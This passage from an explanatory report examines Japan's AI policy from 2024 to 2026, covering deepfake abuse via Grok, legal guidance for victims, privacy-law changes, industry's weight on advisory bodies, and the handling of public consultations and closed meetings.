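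In early 2026, people used Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Kimi Onoda, the minister in charge of AI strategy, said in January that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if X did not improve them. That month, X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Authorities in several other countries were also pressing the company, so it is hard to tell how much Japan's request contributed.

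The Justice Ministry's August report clarified the position in civil law. The panel thought that putting an actor's face on a naked body and posting the image online would very likely violate the actor's rights, even if the poster made no money. It thought the result would be much the same for an ordinary person. The victim could seek compensation and ask the platform to remove the image. She would not need to show that strangers recognised her, as long as she could recognise herself.

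This guidance is useful, but it creates no new right or criminal offence. The victim still has to take action herself, often against someone she can't name. The panel's reasoning about companies that sell imitation tools is also limited, because it relies on the commercial value of a famous face or voice. A schoolgirl whose classmates use an undressing app has a good claim against the classmates, but the report sets out no similar claim against the app's developer. The EU's new ban on such apps applies directly to developers.

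A July 2026 election law provides for labels on AI images. Labels may help voters who would otherwise mistake a fake picture of a candidate for a real one, but they do little for someone in a sexual deepfake, who suffers even when everyone knows the image is fake.

### Personal data

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations and the Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom objected to another July 2026 change, which lets organisations share sensitive personal data, including medical histories and criminal records, without the person's consent if the purpose is statistical. When the privacy regulator planned the reform, it counted some AI development as statistical work, so the change could give developers data they would otherwise need consent to use.

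The regulator reasoned that statistics no longer relate to particular individuals and so pose little risk to them. This is a good argument about the finished statistics, but it is weaker for the period before they exist, when a second organisation may hold a patient's records without having asked her. If that organisation leaks the records or uses them for something else, the harm is the same as with any other medical data, and the patient has lost the chance to refuse.

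## The criticism that industry has too much say and the public too little

In the winter of 2024–25, the government invited comments on its draft AI policy, and individuals asked it to include the owners of training data among its advisers. The request reflects a broader complaint that the policy serves industry, depends on industry's advice and leaves the public few ways to take part. Few named critics have made all three points, so much of the evidence comes from official membership lists and minutes.

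### Competitiveness as the aim

Ministers have openly said they want Japan to become the world's most "AI-friendly" country. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, repeated the goal on 4 February 2025, when the council and the study group met to discuss the public comments. He said the government also wanted to minimise risks, but that its basic stance would not change, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). In an early outline of the bill, officials listed four principles. The first was Japan's ability to develop AI and the international competitiveness of its AI industry, and the third was transparency and proper conduct.

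Some commenters wanted other priorities. One suggested that Japan aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI. Another wanted the state to put human rights and risk management ahead of innovation and company profits. NAFCA, an anime industry association, complained that other countries were regulating AI to protect their own people's rights while Japan was giving its people's rights away. The council and study group's secretariat recorded that officials told all three their comments would serve as reference for future policy.

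*AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, links the government's aims to public distrust. It calls the policy "competitiveness-driven" and compares it with the My Number identity card, which the government promoted despite persistent public criticism. The article points out that the government, rather than the public, is pushing for AI adoption, so people who distrust the government and big companies may distrust AI as well.

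This is plausible, but the foundation offers it as one of three possible explanations, alongside gloomy expectations about the economy and little experience of using AI, and doesn't test them against each other. Japanese attitudes to AI were even more pessimistic in 2022, before the council existed, so its policy can't have created the pessimism. The foundation also shares the government's wish for wider use of AI, and recommends useful public services, retraining, and quick, targeted laws on problems such as deepfakes.

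Two of the government's advisers have made a similar criticism. In June 2026 the expert panel discussed the second AI Basic Plan and strategies for using AI in particular fields. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo said the strategies leaned somewhat towards the economy and innovation, and that fairness, human rights and justice also mattered, especially in public services and care. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, thought the drafts included too little about gender-based violence and minorities, according to the panel's minutes. Neither opposes the policy as a whole, and Ikegai welcomed the promise to keep reviewing the AI law.

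The Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against the AI bill in the Lower House's Cabinet Committee on 18 April 2025. Two other opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin, voted for it with the ruling coalition. The Communists' objection, described in Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), was mainly about weapons.

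Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist member, noted that the bill described AI as important for national security. He linked this to a Japan-US agreement to research AI for drones that would fly alongside fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had already presented a concept for drones that could carry weapons. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for the bill, replied that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa wanted the government to rule out all military use. The weekly gives no reason for Reiwa's vote. Shiokawa's argument has little to do with whether the bill favoured AI companies over the public.

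### Who advises the government

There is little documentation of the charge that industry dominates the advisory bodies. Apart from the requests to include rightsholders, one commenter in 2025 called it dangerous to appoint interested parties to the body that directs AI policy. But the Cabinet Office publishes members' names and employers, so anyone can count how many come from industry.

The council had eight members, according to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Three ran companies: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the data-centre company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, a creators' agency. Four were university researchers and one was a lawyer. The table also uses the study group's official list, the expert panel's minutes from November 2025, and 日本時事新聞's report on the reform working group's membership.

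| Body | Members | From companies or industry groups | From consumer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Policy Study Group | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Strategy Expert Panel | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Reform working group | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Industry has never held half the seats. Legal scholars sat on three of the four bodies. One of these scholars, Susumu Hirano, warned the study group about hiring software. Another law professor, George Shishido of the University of Tokyo, chairs the reform working group.

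Still, some company members have asked for policies that could help their own businesses. At the expert panel's meeting in November 2025, Tanaka asked for the public sector to use more AI, to create opportunities for Japanese AI companies, and for investment in infrastructure, including cloud services. Yosuke Okada, who heads the AI company ABEJA, asked for tax relief for small firms that adopt AI and public support for growing companies. Ministers need advice from people who build AI, and these members' interests are publicly known. The panel's weakness is that no member has the job of speaking for consumers.

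The study group did have such a member, Yuka Kakinuma, from a national association of consumer advisers. The government has since sent many consumer questions to a separate panel under the Consumer Commission. In October 2026, Shishido and another law professor proposed to that panel that consumer groups use AI to analyse complaints and alert the authorities, according to 日本時事新聞's *消費者団体にもAIを 苦情の分析や当局への通報を提案 消費者委の専門調査会で法学者2人* (2026). The panel hears consumers' concerns, but it isn't drafting the changes to the AI law.

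Sadoshima has come closest to representing creators. At the expert panel, he warned that AI content often appeared to infringe copyright and that the state could not leave Japanese companies to deal with the problem alone. But he is an agent and company president, and no creators' association had a seat on any of the four bodies.

At the council's meeting in June 2025, one member said that many creators opposed AI because they did not understand it well enough, and that they needed to be educated. The member also accepted that unclear rules on rights made creators anxious, and asked for guidelines to protect them. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) omits the speaker's name, but Sadoshima was the only one of the five members present who worked in entertainment. Groups such as CODA and NSK, which blame AI companies' conduct rather than creators' ignorance, had to make their case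 to a separate government study group on intellectual property.

Many of the outside witnesses also came from companies. On 10 September 2024 the study group heard from ABEJA, the AI developer Preferred Networks, the delivery company Yamato Transport and a specialist in technical standards. ABEJA's lawyer and the speaker from Preferred Networks both recommended relying on existing law and soft law, and opposed special rules for large models. The study group later reached much the same conclusions.

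This doesn't prove that the companies had too much influence on the group, because their arguments may simply have been good. But the order of events gives critics some support. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records that, at the end of the hearing, one member said the broad direction had become clear from industry's point of view and hoped later meetings would consider the general public and other countries. The next meeting, two days later, included a speaker from Google (Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024).

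The reform working group followed a similar pattern. At its second meeting, on 11 November 2026, it heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A Sakana AI co-founder also sits on the expert panel that the working group belongs to. There is no public sign that the group heard from creators, consumer groups or victims before it produced its outline a week later. According to 日本時事新聞, the government separately invited companies to report rules that hinder their use of AI, for a new council on AI and digital reform that will also discuss the AI law.

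It made sense to hear companies first, since the proposed duties would fall on AI providers and officials need to know how those companies test their models. The group also later proposed penalties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry controls the outcome. But victims of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, for example, could have told the group things about the attack's effects that a developer could not.

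### What the 2025 consultation changed

The best-documented test of public influence is the consultation on the draft interim report. It ran for four weeks from 27 December 2024, over the New Year holidays. It drew 4,557 comments, with 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations.

Many individuals argued that existing law and guidelines were not enough and that Japan needed rules with penalties. They also called for developers to disclose their training data and for measures against deepfakes, such as watermarks. Companies and associations wrote more about limiting the burden of official investigations and certification, and about keeping Japan's rules in line with those abroad.

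| Request | Who made it | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties, because voluntary measures are not enough | Individuals | Added examples of what a future guideline could ask of developers, and of crimes that existing law already covers |
| Compulsory labels on AI-made content | Record industry, NAFCA, individuals | Added that such duties are one example of a measure against false information |
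| Hearings with owners of training data | Individuals | Noted the request for future reference |
| A law on suicide prevention in the table of risks | An individual | Added it |
| A mention of AI's promise for science and creativity | Electronics industry association | Added it |

The council and the study group discussed the results at a 30-minute joint meeting on 4 February 2025. Nineteen advisers attended, which left about a minute and a half for each, before subtracting the time for ministers' speeches. Officials told them the edits did not change the report's substance, and nobody objected to the final text.

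Kiuchi, the minister, said his officials had considered each comment carefully and would use the rejected ones in later policy. The secretariat's published replies run to dozens of pages, but most repeat the same sentence about using comments for future reference. Google, Amazon and other companies received that reply too, but this mattered less to them because the draft already relied on existing law and guidelines, as many of them wanted.

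By then, officials were also drafting the bill. In a Cabinet Office paper dated 20 January 2025, three days before the consultation closed, they answered legal reviewers' detailed questions about its wording, including the choice between two Japanese phrases for "for" and "relating to". The drafting was so far advanced that commenters had little realistic chance of changing the basic approach, although the government could still have altered the text. Some overlap was natural because the government wanted to submit the bill in that session of parliament.

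The consultation shows what worried the people who took part, and that officials were willing to correct details but not to reconsider penalties. Its numbers don't measure public opinion as a poll would, because people chose whether to take part and each individual sent more than two comments on average.

### Short deadlines and closed papers

In 2026 the government gave people much less time to comment. The consultation on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan ran for five days, from 19 to 23 June, including a weekend. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business federation, complained that this was far too short for a plan with such wide effects, even though the law did not require a consultation. It asked for about a month, and said it had already complained about a similar process for the guidelines under the AI Promotion Act.

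JANE's complaint partly contradicts the idea that industry gets whatever access it wants. But the federation specifically wanted wide hearings of industry, and a longer deadline would help anyone without a policy department even more.

About 9,000 comments arrived, and the expert panel discussed the plan three days after the deadline. Members disagreed about what the comments meant. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, suspected that AI bots had written many of them and wanted technical measures to stop this. Bots would be a good reason to check who sends comments, but they would not justify giving people less time to write them. Okada of ABEJA thought most comments dealt with wording, misunderstandings or practical details. Ema pointed to concerns about human rights and the environment, and wanted the government to commit clearly to dialogue with citizens.

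Officials have also kept some of the discussion closed. In May 2023 the council met with ministers for an hour, then settled the wording of its first policy paper in a two-hour session for members only. In June 2025 it met for 30 minutes with one paper marked "not public". This was the draft AI chapter of the government's innovation strategy, which Kiuchi described as groundwork for the AI Basic Plan.

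The secrecy extends to the voluntary guidelines. A working group is reviewing the risks listed in the AI Guidelines for Business, and officials withheld their briefing papers from the public at all three of its meetings between August and October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The public can read a summary of what members said, but not the proposals they were discussing.

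The main named critic of this closed style is Hiroki Habuka of CSIS, who wanted an open process to replace the study group's discussions. The AI Governance Association, which largely supported the government's approach in the 2025 consultation, also asked officials to announce meeting dates in advance and let the public observe. The officials replied that they would take note.

The government publishes summaries of the main meetings and most of the papers. Some meetings also gave members much more time than the half-hour sessions did. The study group's hearings in September 2024 lasted 90 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes, and the expert panel met for two hours in November 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

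The expert panel's minutes also name each speaker, which the council's summaries did not. The reform working group again leaves names out, so readers can't tell whether a doubt about regulation came from a law professor or a company head. Ema and Ikegai criticised the government's drafts in front of the minister with their names on record, though members may speak more frankly when they aren't named.

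Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding material. A company that explains how it tests a model for dangerous abilities may reveal valuable methods or help people get around its safeguards. At the February 2025 meeting, one member suggested making decisions as openly as possible and having an independent body audit the parts that had to stay secret.

The government's study group on intellectual property has shown a simpler way to consult industry openly. At its November 2023 meeting, it admitted observers and heard from Microsoft Japan and NSK, the newspaper publishers' association. Officials withheld Microsoft's paper at the company's request but published a transcript that named the speakers.
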